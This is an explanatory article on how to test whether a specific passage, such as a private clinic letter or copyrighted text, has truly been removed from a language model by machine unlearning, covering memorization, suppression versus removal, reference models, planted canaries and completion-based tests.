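# How to test whether a specific sentence or passage has been removed from a language model

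## What it means for a passage to be gone

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and can reproduce some of it word for word. People who wrote that text, or are described in it, sometimes want it removed. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates interest in it to around 2016, when experts began to propose it as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Researchers have since applied it to copyright and safety.

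The smallest unlearning request concerns a single sentence or paragraph. A developer might edit the model to remove the passage, prompt it with the opening words, and get a different continuation. Whether the passage is gone depends on what "gone" means, which depends on how the model stored the passage before the edit.

### How a model holds a passage

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model given "The dog barked at the" might assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate rule then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the model runs again. If the rule draws tokens at random by probability,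 the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs. Always taking the most probable token, called *greedy decoding*, gives the same output every time.

Since the model works one token at a time, the probability that it produces a whole stretch of text is a product. For a prompt followed by 50 particular tokens t₁ to t₅₀:

P(t₁ … t₅₀ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prompt, t₁ … t₄₉)

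The *generation probability* of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives each correct token, so small differences per token compound quickly. A model that gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5 is predicting rather well, yet it will produce the whole passage only about once in 10¹⁵ tries. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about once in 200 tries. To reach 95%, it has to give each token a probability of about 0.999.

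Training sets these numbers. The developer runs text through the model and adjusts its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each actual next token becomes slightly more probable. The model mostly learns general things this way, such as grammar, facts and style. But for some passages, especially ones that occur many times in the training data, the adjustments add up to make the exact wording highly probable. The most extreme case so far is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Lemley and Cooper report that, given 50 tokens from anywhere in the book, the model produces the next 50 verbatim with a probability above 95%, and that a short snippet from the opening was enough to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced nothing close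 to the original text, though it did produce the names of the book's characters, which were not in the prompt.

A passage is *memorized* when its presence in the training data makes the model give it a higher probability than comparable text the model never saw. A high probability alone doesn't establish memorization, since some text is easy to predict. The gap between memorized and unseen text can be very large. For books published after the model's training, Lemley and Cooper give generation probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶.

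The information in a passage is spread across weights that a language model also uses to predict everything else, and even the model's developers typically don't know where a given piece of it is. So nobody can locate and erase the passage as they could the bits of a text file. A developer can remove it cleanly by deleting it from the training dataset and training a new model from scratch, but for a large model this is usually far too expensive. The cheaper methods all adjust the existing model's weights, and someone then has to find out what the adjustment did.

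### Three things "gone" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a clinic's letter about a patient ends up on a public web page, and from there in a training set. The passage in question is 100 tokens long, roughly 75 English words. Its first 50 tokens, the *prefix*, give the patient's name, the clinic and the date of the visit. The other 50, the *suffix*, give the diagnosis and the drug. Given the prefix, the model reproduces the suffix exactly.

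The length of the suffix matters because 10 tokens are too easy to guess, and a model is much less likely to guess 50 by luck. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, prompted OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, with the openings of Wikipedia passages. When they asked for only the next 10 tokens, the model correctly continued passages it had never seen about 24% as often as passages from its training data.

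Now the developer edits the model. The edit could have any of these goals:

1. The model does not output the passage. Neither the prefix nor any ordinary prompt brings up the suffix.
2. The model holds no readable information about the passage. Nobody can recover the wording or the content, whether by asking questions, by inspecting the numbers inside the model, or by training it a little further.
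3. The model is what training without the passage would have produced.

*Removal* means that the edited model holds no more information about the passage than a *reference model*, which is trained in the same way but without the passage. Requiring literally no readable information would be too strict, because a model trained without the letter would still put some probability on the right diagnosis. Other pages describe what the clinic treats, and a local newspaper may have mentioned that the patient was ill. *Suppression* means that the passage no longer appears in ordinary output but the model still holds information about it.

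Suppression is easy to achieve. The crudest method is an output filter, a program that checks the model's text and blocks the letter before any user sees it. The filter leaves the weights unchanged. As Bogen and colleagues point out, the operator may even have to keep the information on file to recognize it, despite the request to delete it.

Changing the weights can leave the developer in much the same position. Suppose an edit lowers the generation probability of the suffix from 0.95 to 10⁻¹⁰. Someone sampling one completion per second would wait about 300 years, on average, to see it, so in practice the model has stopped reciting the letter. But if clinic letters are like books in this respect, 10⁻¹⁰ is still at least a million times the probability of a comparable letter that the model never saw. Anyone with access to the probabilities can measure that difference without waiting for the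 text to appear.

### How developers edit models, and on what they test the edits

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the *forget set*, the text to unlearn, less probable. Nothing in the objective limits how far this goes. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model soon produces gibberish, an outcome they call catastrophic collapse.

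Their alternative, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), puts a brake on the process. For each piece of forget text it minimizes

(2/β) × log(1 + (p_edited / p_original)^β)

where the two p's are the probabilities that the edited and the original model give the text, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start the two are equal and each step has the full force of gradient ascent. As p_edited drops, the force fades. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) accordingly describes NPO as a stabilized form of gradient ascent. (Papers on NPO call the original model the "reference model", which invites confusion with a model trained without the passage.)

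In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the comparison with the original model puts too little pressure on strongly memorized text and wastes effort on text that the model barely memorized. Their variant, *SimNPO*, drops the comparison and uses the text's log-probability averaged over its length. The objection matters for single passages because a passage that somebody has noticed and complained about is likely to be strongly memorized. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes SimNPO in a study of unlearning individual claims.

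*Representation misdirection* (RMU) changes the model's *hidden states*, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Training pushes the hidden states for the forget text toward a random direction and keeps those for other text close to their old values, so that the later layers receive little usable information when the unwanted subject comes up.

A developer can also train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This teaches the model a new reply, but there's no particular reason to expect it to erase the information behind the old one. Fan and colleagues compared models trained this way with models retrained without the data, and a statistical test distinguished the two (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹).

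Much of the evidence on these methods comes from a few benchmarks. *TOFU* consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the model can't have learned about these authors anywhere else, researchers can produce a reference model with just another round of fine-tuning.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties. Three matter to the owner of the text: whether the model reproduces it verbatim, whether the model answers questions about it, and whether one can tell that it was in the training data. The other three matter to whoever runs the model: how well it keeps its other abilities, how it handles large removal requests, and how it handles repeated ones.

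*WMDP* is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It measures whether an edited model still gives the right answers. It doesn't test whether the model can recite a passage, so its results are only indirect evidence about whether a particular passage is gone.

The news half of MUSE provides a measured example of suppression without removal. Fan and colleagues report scores for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each measuring the overlap between the model's text and the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100.

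| Model | Continuing the articles to forget | Questions about the articles to forget | Questions about the articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.29 | 62.93 | 54.31 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.75 | 33.32 | 53.79 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 2.53 | 56.93 | 37.58 |
| SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 39.65 |

The NPO model almost stopped reproducing the wording of the articles but kept most of their content. When it was asked to continue the articles, its score fell from 58 to under 3. On questions about the same articles, its score moved only a fifth of the way from its old value to that of the retrained model. Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that the articles had been removed.

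The low continuation score is suspicious. The retrained model never saw the articles and still scores 20.75, because two plausible continuations of the same news story share many words. The edited model scores only 2.53, so its output overlaps with the articles less than it would by chance. Lee and colleagues use the term over-unlearning for a related failure, in which the edit makes a text so abnormally improbable that the low probability can reveal that the text was in the training data. Gradient ascent fails differently. It leaves the model unable to answer questions about any articles, which would not result from training without the unwanted ones.

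A model trained without a text can also still output something very like it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the training images included people's own photographs of him. Similarly, if a second website copied the clinic letter, retraining without the first page would achieve very little, so "without the passage" has to mean without any copy or near-copy of it.

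### What the complaint demands

Which goal matters depends on who is complaining, and about what.

Suppose the complaint is about copyright. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", and no US court has yet decided whether a model's weights can be one. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court found the opposite for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. *Harry Potter* in Llama would meet this test, but a work that appears once in thousands of attempts probably would not, on the reasoning that the model then assembles the text during output instead of storing it.

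They hold this view tentatively. One output in a thousand may be far more probable than any of the other 999, and a search for the most probable sequence can then return it every time. They would prefer a rule based only on what models actually output.

On their reading, an edit that lowered the suffix's probability to 10⁻¹⁰ might well be enough for a copyright owner, even with plenty of information left in the weights. A filter is a less certain defence. If the weights do contain a copy, making that copy is on its face an infringement even if nobody sees it, though Lemley and Cooper think a court might dismiss a copy that users can't extract as too trivial to matter. What counts as "relatively little effort" also depends on current extraction methods, so a model could pass now and fail in two years even if nobody changes it.

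The patient's complaint is harder to satisfy. Lee and colleagues use a similar example, a patient's record in the training data of a medical diagnosis model. If an outsider can tell that the record was there, they can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never outputs any of it. Suppressing the suffix would not prevent this. And if the objection is that nobody consented to the use of the letter, then the model's output is arguably irrelevant, and only training without the letter would address the objection.

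The legal requirements here are less clear. Bogen and colleagues say the application of the GDPR's right to erasure to trained models is still debated. They also cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide information from search results, but not necessarily to delete it from storage, which looks much more like suppression than removal. So a privacy claim may require more than a copyright claim, but it would be wrong to assume that it always does.

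For safety, the exact wording hardly matters. Instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous in paraphrase, and removing one document from the training data does little if the model can reconstruct them from others. A safety test should therefore measure what the model can still help someone do.

### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

If a test gets the name of the drug out of the edited model without supplying it, and a model that never saw the letter would not have produced the name, then something of the letter remains, no matter how many other tests found nothing. A negative result shows only that this test didn't find any of the letter with these prompts and this way of scoring.

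Cooper and colleagues build this asymmetry into their method. They claim memorization when a passage's generation probability exceeds a threshold calibrated on text the model never saw. Otherwise they make no claim, and they stress that a probability below the threshold is not evidence against memorization. Lemley and Cooper are similarly careful about *Sandman Slim*, writing that the model "apparently" did not retain enough of the book for anyone to extract it. They expect later methods to extract more than today's.

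So far, each new method of testing for memorized text has found text that the previous one missed. Early studies relied on greedy decoding and missed text that repeated sampling later produced. Sampling for exact matches then missed many near-verbatim copies, which differ from the original in a comma or a spelling.

A test may produce a positive result by supplying the information itself. The most obvious case is a prompt that contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues found that a capable model repeats text it was never trained on just as readily. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case. Some evaluators use a computer search to find a 100-token string that makes an edited model answer WMDP questions again. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can carry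 about 1,500 bits of information and that the answers it brought out amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

The same arithmetic applies to the clinic letter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix takes at most about 750 bits to specify, and a prompt of 50 freely chosen tokens can encode all of it. Finding a prompt that produces the suffix by searching for one is therefore poor evidence that the letter is still in the model, unless the same search fails on similar letters the model never saw.

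A negative result is harder to check. It is some evidence that the letter is gone if the same test found the letter in the model before the edit, since that shows the test can detect it. The evidence is stronger if a reference model gives the same result as the edited one. Even then, the result covers only one test, and another test may check for the letter elsewhere.

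## Comparison with a model that never saw the passage

Suppose the edited model is given the opening of the clinic letter and assigns the patient's actual drug a probability of 4%. If the clinic prescribes that drug to many people, a model that never saw the letter might also assign it 4%, so the result would not show whether the edited model retains anything from the letter. But if a model that never saw the letter would assign it 0.1%, the edited model still retains some information from it. We can't distinguish these cases by testing the edited model alone. Every other score has the same problem, so researchers use retraining without the passage as the standard for judging tests that need less compute.

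Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for edits meant to make a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. For other goals, they suggest words like suppression, editing or obfuscation. They object to the current usage partly because papers with different aims use the same label and then borrow each other's benchmark metrics. A method can therefore score well because the model no longer discloses the text, even though nobody compared that model with a retrained one.

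### What a reference model costs

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of training tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained and retrained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on about 34 billion tokens in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Llama 3.1 70B has 25 times as many weights, and Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Training a single reference model for Llama 3.1 70B, even to check a passage of 100 tokens, would therefore take about 11,000 times as much computation as training one of those 2.8-billion-weight models.

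A comparison model takes much less computing to make if the passage entered during *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. The developer can repeat only that step without the passage, starting from the model as it was before fine-tuning. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) needed about ten minutes to fine-tune each new copy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. This is a large reason why so much of the evidence on unlearning comes from fine-tuned models.

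One reference model isn't enough. Two training runs on the same data produce different models because some details, such as the order of the texts, are random. If the edited model gives the drug a probability of 4% and the only reference model gives it 2%, the gap could be due to chance. If 19 reference models all give it a lower probability than the edited model does, chance is a poor explanation, because an edited model that was just like them would rank highest of the 20 only one time in 20.

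Chance also affects the model that the developer edits. Researchers who evaluate an editing method often train one model and then edit it several times. With I trained models and J edits of each, Lanyon and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

(V_train + V_edit / J) / I

where V_train is the variance due to training and V_edit the variance due to editing. More edits of a single model shrink only the V_edit term. In their image-classification experiments, one deterministic method gave exactly the same result every time on the same model, so repeating it looked perfectly reliable. Across separately trained models, its accuracy on the images to forget had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Models retrained without the images usually varied much less than that, which is good news for anyone who can afford only a few of them.

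Editing methods may be unable to achieve *retrain equivalence*, which means behaviour identical to that of a model retrained without the data. Developers train large models in stages, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that models that went through the same stages in different orders diverged during unlearning. The damage to their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20%. A method that uses only the forget set, without knowledge of the model's training history, can't match retraining in every case. The paper concludes that the field should rethink its definition of unlearning.

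That conclusion seems stronger than the result supports. The result limits what such methods can achieve, but anyone with the resources can still train a reference model through the same stages in the same order and measure how far the edited model differs from it. Removal also requires less than identical behaviour, since it concerns only what the model retains about the passage.

### Deleting the text and training again

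Liu and colleagues carried out the ideal procedure on a large number of sequences at once:

1. They trained a model from scratch on educational web pages.
2. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the cases in which greedy decoding reproduced the next 25 exactly. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, there were 151,598 of these 50-token sequences.
3. They deleted the sequences from the training data. The weakest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The strongest deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.
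4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same prompts.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word after exact filtering, but only about 1% after the five-token filter.

Near-copies that stayed in the training data explain most of the 40%. One of the surviving sequences asks where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms is, and another, from the same website, asks the same about the English Ragsdale family. A model trained without one page can still learn the wording from the other. A standard definition of dyslexia also survived, as did blocks of citation text from a study-guide site. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. As the filter got stricter, a larger share of the survivors was text that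 a model can continue without having seen it, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed the missing text from unrelated material.

Cooper and colleagues object to using this result as evidence that models recite text they never saw. By their definition, a sequence is unseen only if the training data contains nothing within a chosen number of token changes of it. Many of the deleted sequences fail this condition because near-copies remain in the data. Liu and colleagues similarly call such sequences members of the training set under a different definition, so the two papers disagree less than it first appears. The retrained model isn't a reference model for the sequences whose near-copies it saw.

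Even a search that tolerates small changes can miss texts from which a model can learn a passage. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, they replaced roughly half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these, even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original. None of the damaged versions would come close to meeting Cooper and colleagues' standard for near-verbatim extraction, which allows five changed tokens in 50. The experiment was a deliberate attack, and the natural data contained nothing like it.

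For the Roman numerals, by contrast, the retrained model is a suitable reference. It also completes the sequence, so a completion by the edited model is not evidence that any of the passage remains. Liu and colleagues warn developers that, in such cases, someone who needs a text never to appear may need a filter even after a perfect retraining.

### Finding every copy

Both retraining and editing start from a list of the text to leave out. The list may be short for a clinic letter, but it's very hard to complete for anything that people quote.

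Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, using 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts. They searched a training corpus for word sequences from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matches of five words covered 94% of the lyrics, and matches of 25 words covered 56%. The matching text came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, the song turns up in documents such as a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a sandwich review.

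Parts of a text can also appear in a corpus collected before the text was written. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a corpus from before the song's release when compared in seven-word sequences, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If the singer's publisher asked for the song to be removed, it's not obvious whether the poem should be removed too.

Jha and colleagues then tested whether a search engine could compile a usable forget set. For each model, they picked 50 works that it could partly recite, searched for matching text, and passed the results to an editing method. They counted the 100-character stretches that the model would still produce with a probability of at least 0.001, given the preceding 100 characters. They did the same for works that nobody had asked to suppress. As a stress test, they also used the test stretches themselves as the forget set instead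 of the search results. The table gives averages over three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. UNDIAL trains a model toward its own predictions, with the probability of the unwanted tokens lowered.

| Forget set | Editing method | Fall in recitable text, requested works | Fall in recitable text, other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
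| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| The test stretches themselves | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| The test stretches themselves | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| The test stretches themselves | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |

No combination was selective. Whenever the requested works became hard to recite, most of the others did too. Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share supporting text in the corpus. That may be part of the reason, but it seems unlikely that a model trained without 50 songs would lose more than 80% of its ability to recite other songs. The edits seem to suppress recitation in general more than they reproduce the absence of particular texts. The study included no retrained models, so it can't test this. It also doesn't isolate the effect of search quality, because the searches returned forget sets of different sizes and larger sets meant more training steps.

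Errors in the list distort the reference model as well. If the list misses copies, the reference model learns the passage from them, and an edited model that still holds the passage will wrongly pass the comparison. If the list is too broad, the reference model lacks ordinary knowledge that the edited model should still have, and a successful edit will look like a failure. The five-token filter was far too broad, deleting about 31% of all the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. It deleted so much partly because it was matching a great many sequences at once. A filter for one letter would delete much less, but it would still catch any page that shared a common five-token phrase with the letter.

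### Planted sentences

Researchers can avoid the search by writing the passage themselves. They insert this *planted sentence*, or canary, into the training data, so they know how many copies there are and when the model was trained on them.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough version of this comparison, using pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights. One model in each pair was trained on an ordinary web corpus of 100 or 500 billion tokens. The other was trained on the same corpus in nearly the same order, plus planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. Wei and colleagues first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts, then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The unplanted model in each pair is a reference for all the planted texts together, and the texts assigned zero copies are matched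 controls for the rest. Someone developing an editing method can try it on the planted model and compare the result with the unplanted one, without paying to train either.

Planting also makes possible a test that needs no reference model at all. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted sentences with a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit endings. After training, they ranked all billion sentences by the probability that the model gave them, with the most probable at rank 1, and defined

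exposure = log₂(number of possible sentences) − log₂(rank of the planted sentence)

The result is in bits. With a billion possibilities, it ranges from 0 at the last rank to log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, at rank 1. Rank 1,000 gives about 20 bits, and rank 500 million gives 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses someone needs to reach the right number when guessing in the model's order.

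The model in the example was tiny by current standards, with about 600,000 weights. The planted number ranked first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117. Greedy decoding from "The random number is" would still have missed it, because the most probable next digit was 0 and the planted number starts with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to catch increases in probability that, as here, are too slight to affect what the model writes.

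If the model never trained on the sentence, its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to a billion, even if the model gives some digits much higher probability than others, because the researcher drew the number at random, independently of the model. So the chance of a rank of r or better is exactly r divided by a billion, and the chance of an exposure of at least k bits is 2⁻ᵏ, apart from rounding. An exposure of at least 10 bits would occur by luck about once in 1,000 cases. Because these chances can be calculated, the researcher doesn't need to train reference models to learn what scores are normal for a model that never saw the sentence, as they would with an ordinary passage.

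Ranking a billion sentences is slow, but the test needs only a sample. If the planted number ranks above 9,999 others drawn at random, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 10,000. The sample can't show the number's exact rank in the full list, so Carlini and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolating.

Very low exposure after an edit can indicate over-unlearning rather than successful removal. For example, if gradient ascent makes the planted number the least probable of the billion, its exposure is 0, but a model that never saw the number would rank it last only once in a billion times. Successful removal should leave the number with an unremarkable rank, so the test should count ranks near the very bottom, as well as those near the top, as evidence against successful removal.

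The numbers close to the planted one are also worth checking. In the original experiment, almost all the runners-up differed from it by only a digit or two. An edit aimed at the exact sentence could push 281265017 into the middle of the list but leave 281265117 near the top. In a model that never saw the planted number, the numbers close to it would also have random ranks.

An unremarkable rank for one number is weak evidence of removal, since a model that still holds some information may also rank it there. It's better to plant several hundred numbers and check all their ranks after the edit. If the edit removed them, about 5% should fall in the top 5% of their lists and about 5% in the bottom 5%. An excess at either end means some information is left, even if no single number stands out.

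### When planted text misleads

Once a model has finished training, the only way to plant a sentence in it is to train it further. For the clinic letter, planted text can therefore show only how well an editing method works on other sentences, and the letter may not behave like them.

How well a model remembers a planted sentence depends partly on when it last saw it. Carlini and colleagues inserted a sentence at the same point in every pass through the training data and found that its exposure jumped right after the model saw it, then mostly declined until the next time. Wei and colleagues inserted text at different phases of training and found that models can forget text that stops appearing. A sentence planted just before the edit is therefore fresher than a letter seen early in training, and the edit may affect it differently. A sentence planted very early may have faded during ordinary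 training, and a tester could wrongly attribute that forgetting to the edit. Measuring exposure just before the edit guards against this mistake.

How well a model memorizes a planted sentence depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, Carlini and colleagues found a planted sentence fully memorized after four insertions. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the next words of an email and was trained on billions of word sequences, 10,000 insertions produced an exposure of only about 10 bits. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted the same texts in the smaller and the larger corpus. A researcher who plants 256 copies to get a clear signal may therefore end up with a sentence that the model has memorized far more strongly than a letter it saw once. The planted copies are also identical,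 whereas a real text tends to spread as excerpts and misquotations.

A model can't work out a random number from anything else. This is an advantage, but it also makes the number unlike a letter about a patient, because it has no paraphrases and no other facts depend on it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) examined how much such differences matter. They fine-tuned several models on invented biographical facts, varying only how the training text expressed them, and then tried to make the models forget some of the facts.

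They edited the models using gradient ascent and *task vectors*. The second method trains a copy of the model heavily on the unwanted text, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. As they increased the strength of the edit, they measured how well the model retained the facts to forget and the facts to keep. They summarized each series of measurements in a score. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost both kinds of fact at about the same rate, and a higher score means that the edit was more selective.

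Facts the model learned in three wordings were harder to unlearn than facts it learned in one. Unlearning was easier when only the facts to keep had several wordings. It was also easier when all the facts had several wordings, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model's knowledge being better organized.

The arrangement of the facts had a larger effect. When each training text contained a single fact, scores were mostly around 0.6 or above. When paragraphs contained several facts and the edit was supposed to remove only one or a few of them, nearly all the scores were close to 0.5, so the edits were destroying facts they should have kept about as fast as the ones they were meant to remove. Putting each fact in its own sentence helped substantially, as did removing whole paragraphs.

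A planted sentence that stands alone is therefore close to the easiest case. The clinic letter is probably nearer the hard one, particularly if the patient wants the diagnosis removed but the clinic's address and opening hours, which are in the same paragraph, should stay. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, and they measured knowledge of facts in new wordings, which isn't the same as memory of an exact text. Their results are still a good reason to plant sentences that resemble the real passage, inside ordinary paragraphs and in more than one wording, alongside the random numbers that make the arithmetic exact.

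## Asking the model to complete the passage

Few people who want a passage removed can train a reference model. A test that takes much less computation is to give the edited model the prefix and see whether it writes the suffix. Usually, the prefix and suffix are 50 tokens each, and the model continues the prefix by greedy decoding. The result is an *exact match* only if all 50 generated tokens match the suffix. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard measure, both in research and in developers' reports on new models.

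The test suits models that continue text. Developers train chatbots to reply instead, so a chatbot that receives half a clinic letter may ask what the user wants done with it. That reply isn't evidence that the letter has been removed. The tester should first check that the unedited model recites the letter when given the same prompt.

### Scoring a partial match

By the exact-match rule, a continuation with one wrong comma fails just as badly as unrelated text. *ROUGE-L* gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the output has n and the true suffix has m, then precision is L/n, recall is L/m, and the usual score combines them:

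F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (n + m)

Suppose the true text is "She has epilepsy and takes lamotrigine daily" and the model writes "She has asthma and takes salbutamol daily". Five of the seven words match, so the ROUGE-L score is 10/14, or 0.71, although the output reveals neither the diagnosis nor the drug. If the model writes only "epilepsy, lamotrigine", it reveals both but scores 4/9, or 0.44. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on TOFU, where wrong answers can get high ROUGE-L scores because the correct answers are full sentences with only a few sensitive words. For the clinic letter, it's safer to check separately for the diagnosis and the drug.

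The verbatim score in MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, is the average ROUGE-L F1 over the N texts in the forget set:

VerbMem = (1/N) × Σ ROUGE-L(model's continuation of x, true continuation of x)

Lee and colleagues report this score on a scale from 0 to 100. An average score is a poor guide to a single passage. If a model recites one passage in full and scores 20 on each of 99 others, its average is 20.8, the same as the retrained model's average on the news articles.

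Even a score close to the retrained model's can be misleading. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, the original model scored 99.8 and the retrained one 14.3. A method called Who's Harry Potter scored 18.0 without changing the original model's weights. It trains a second copy of the model further on the books. For each output token, it then takes the original model's probabilities and subtracts a multiple of the amount by which the copy's probabilities exceed them. The combined system mostly stopped reciting the books, but it scored 55.7 on questions about them, while the original scored 59.4 and the retrained model 28.9.

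A very low score can just mean that the edit broke the model. *Apertus*, a 2025 report on a family of open language models, checks for this using the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens in the output, which drops when a model repeats itself. The same ratio, computed on the true suffixes, screens out repetitive text that a model could easily continue without having memorized it.

### One improbable token

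Greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first at each step, so it can make a model look worse or better than it is.

If the edited model gives each correct token of the suffix a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the letter every time, but random sampling produces the exact 50-token suffix only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

Suppose instead that the edit lowered the probability of the suffix's first token to 0.001 and left the other 49 at 0.99. Greedy decoding then picks a different first token and continues with other text, so the letter seems to be gone. But the model can still produce the rest of the suffix. If the tester adds the correct first token to the end of the prompt, greedy decoding recites the other 49, and random sampling does so 61% of the time (0.99⁴⁹).

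The added token can't have supplied the rest of the text, since it carries at most 15 bits and the other 49 tokens can take more than 700 bits to specify. It might still make the rest easier to guess, for instance if it's the first half of a drug's name. Running the same test on a reference model, or with a similar letter that the model never saw, would show how much of the effect is ordinary prediction.

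Something like this happens in real edited models. Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked an edited model's token probabilities on a question whose answer included a number of years. Greedy decoding consistently did not pick the number's first digit. When random sampling did pick it, the model assigned much higher probability to the next digit and to the word "years" after it.

A tester usually doesn't know which token is blocked, so they need to try many starting points. Suppose the blocked token is the tenth in the 50-token suffix, and the tester asks for 20 tokens at a time, each time supplying the true text up to that point. Of the 31 possible starting points, the ten whose 20 tokens include the blocked one fail, and the other 21 succeed. Testing the whole suffix at once would have given a single failure.

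Shorter targets are more likely to avoid the blocked tokens, but they are also easier to guess. If the edit blocked every tenth token, every 20-token target would contain two of them and fail. Only targets of nine tokens or fewer would fit between the blocked tokens, and those are too short to show much. In that case, it would be better to look at each token's probability separately. Forty-five tokens with probabilities near 0.99 and five near 0.001 would be a very odd pattern for a letter the model had never seen.

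Cooper and colleagues run the test across entire books. They take a window of 100 tokens, test whether the model can produce the second half (the suffix) from the first, move 10 characters forward and repeat, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They use overlapping windows because they typically don't know how the developer divided the text for training, and starting a window in a slightly different place can change the result. They then calculate how much of the book is covered by suffixes above a given probability. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% cover 91% of the text, and those with at least 50% cover 43%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Lemley and Cooper's statement that the model continues the book verbatim from any point with a probability above 95%.

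The starting point may matter more if the developer tried to prevent memorization during training. The Apertus developers used *Goldfish loss*, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective. In their tests, the model recited text no more than expected without memorization, for texts it had seen up to 128 times and prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. But the highest-scoring sequences changed with the starting point. *Apertus* suggests that different starting points expose different stretches between the omitted tokens.

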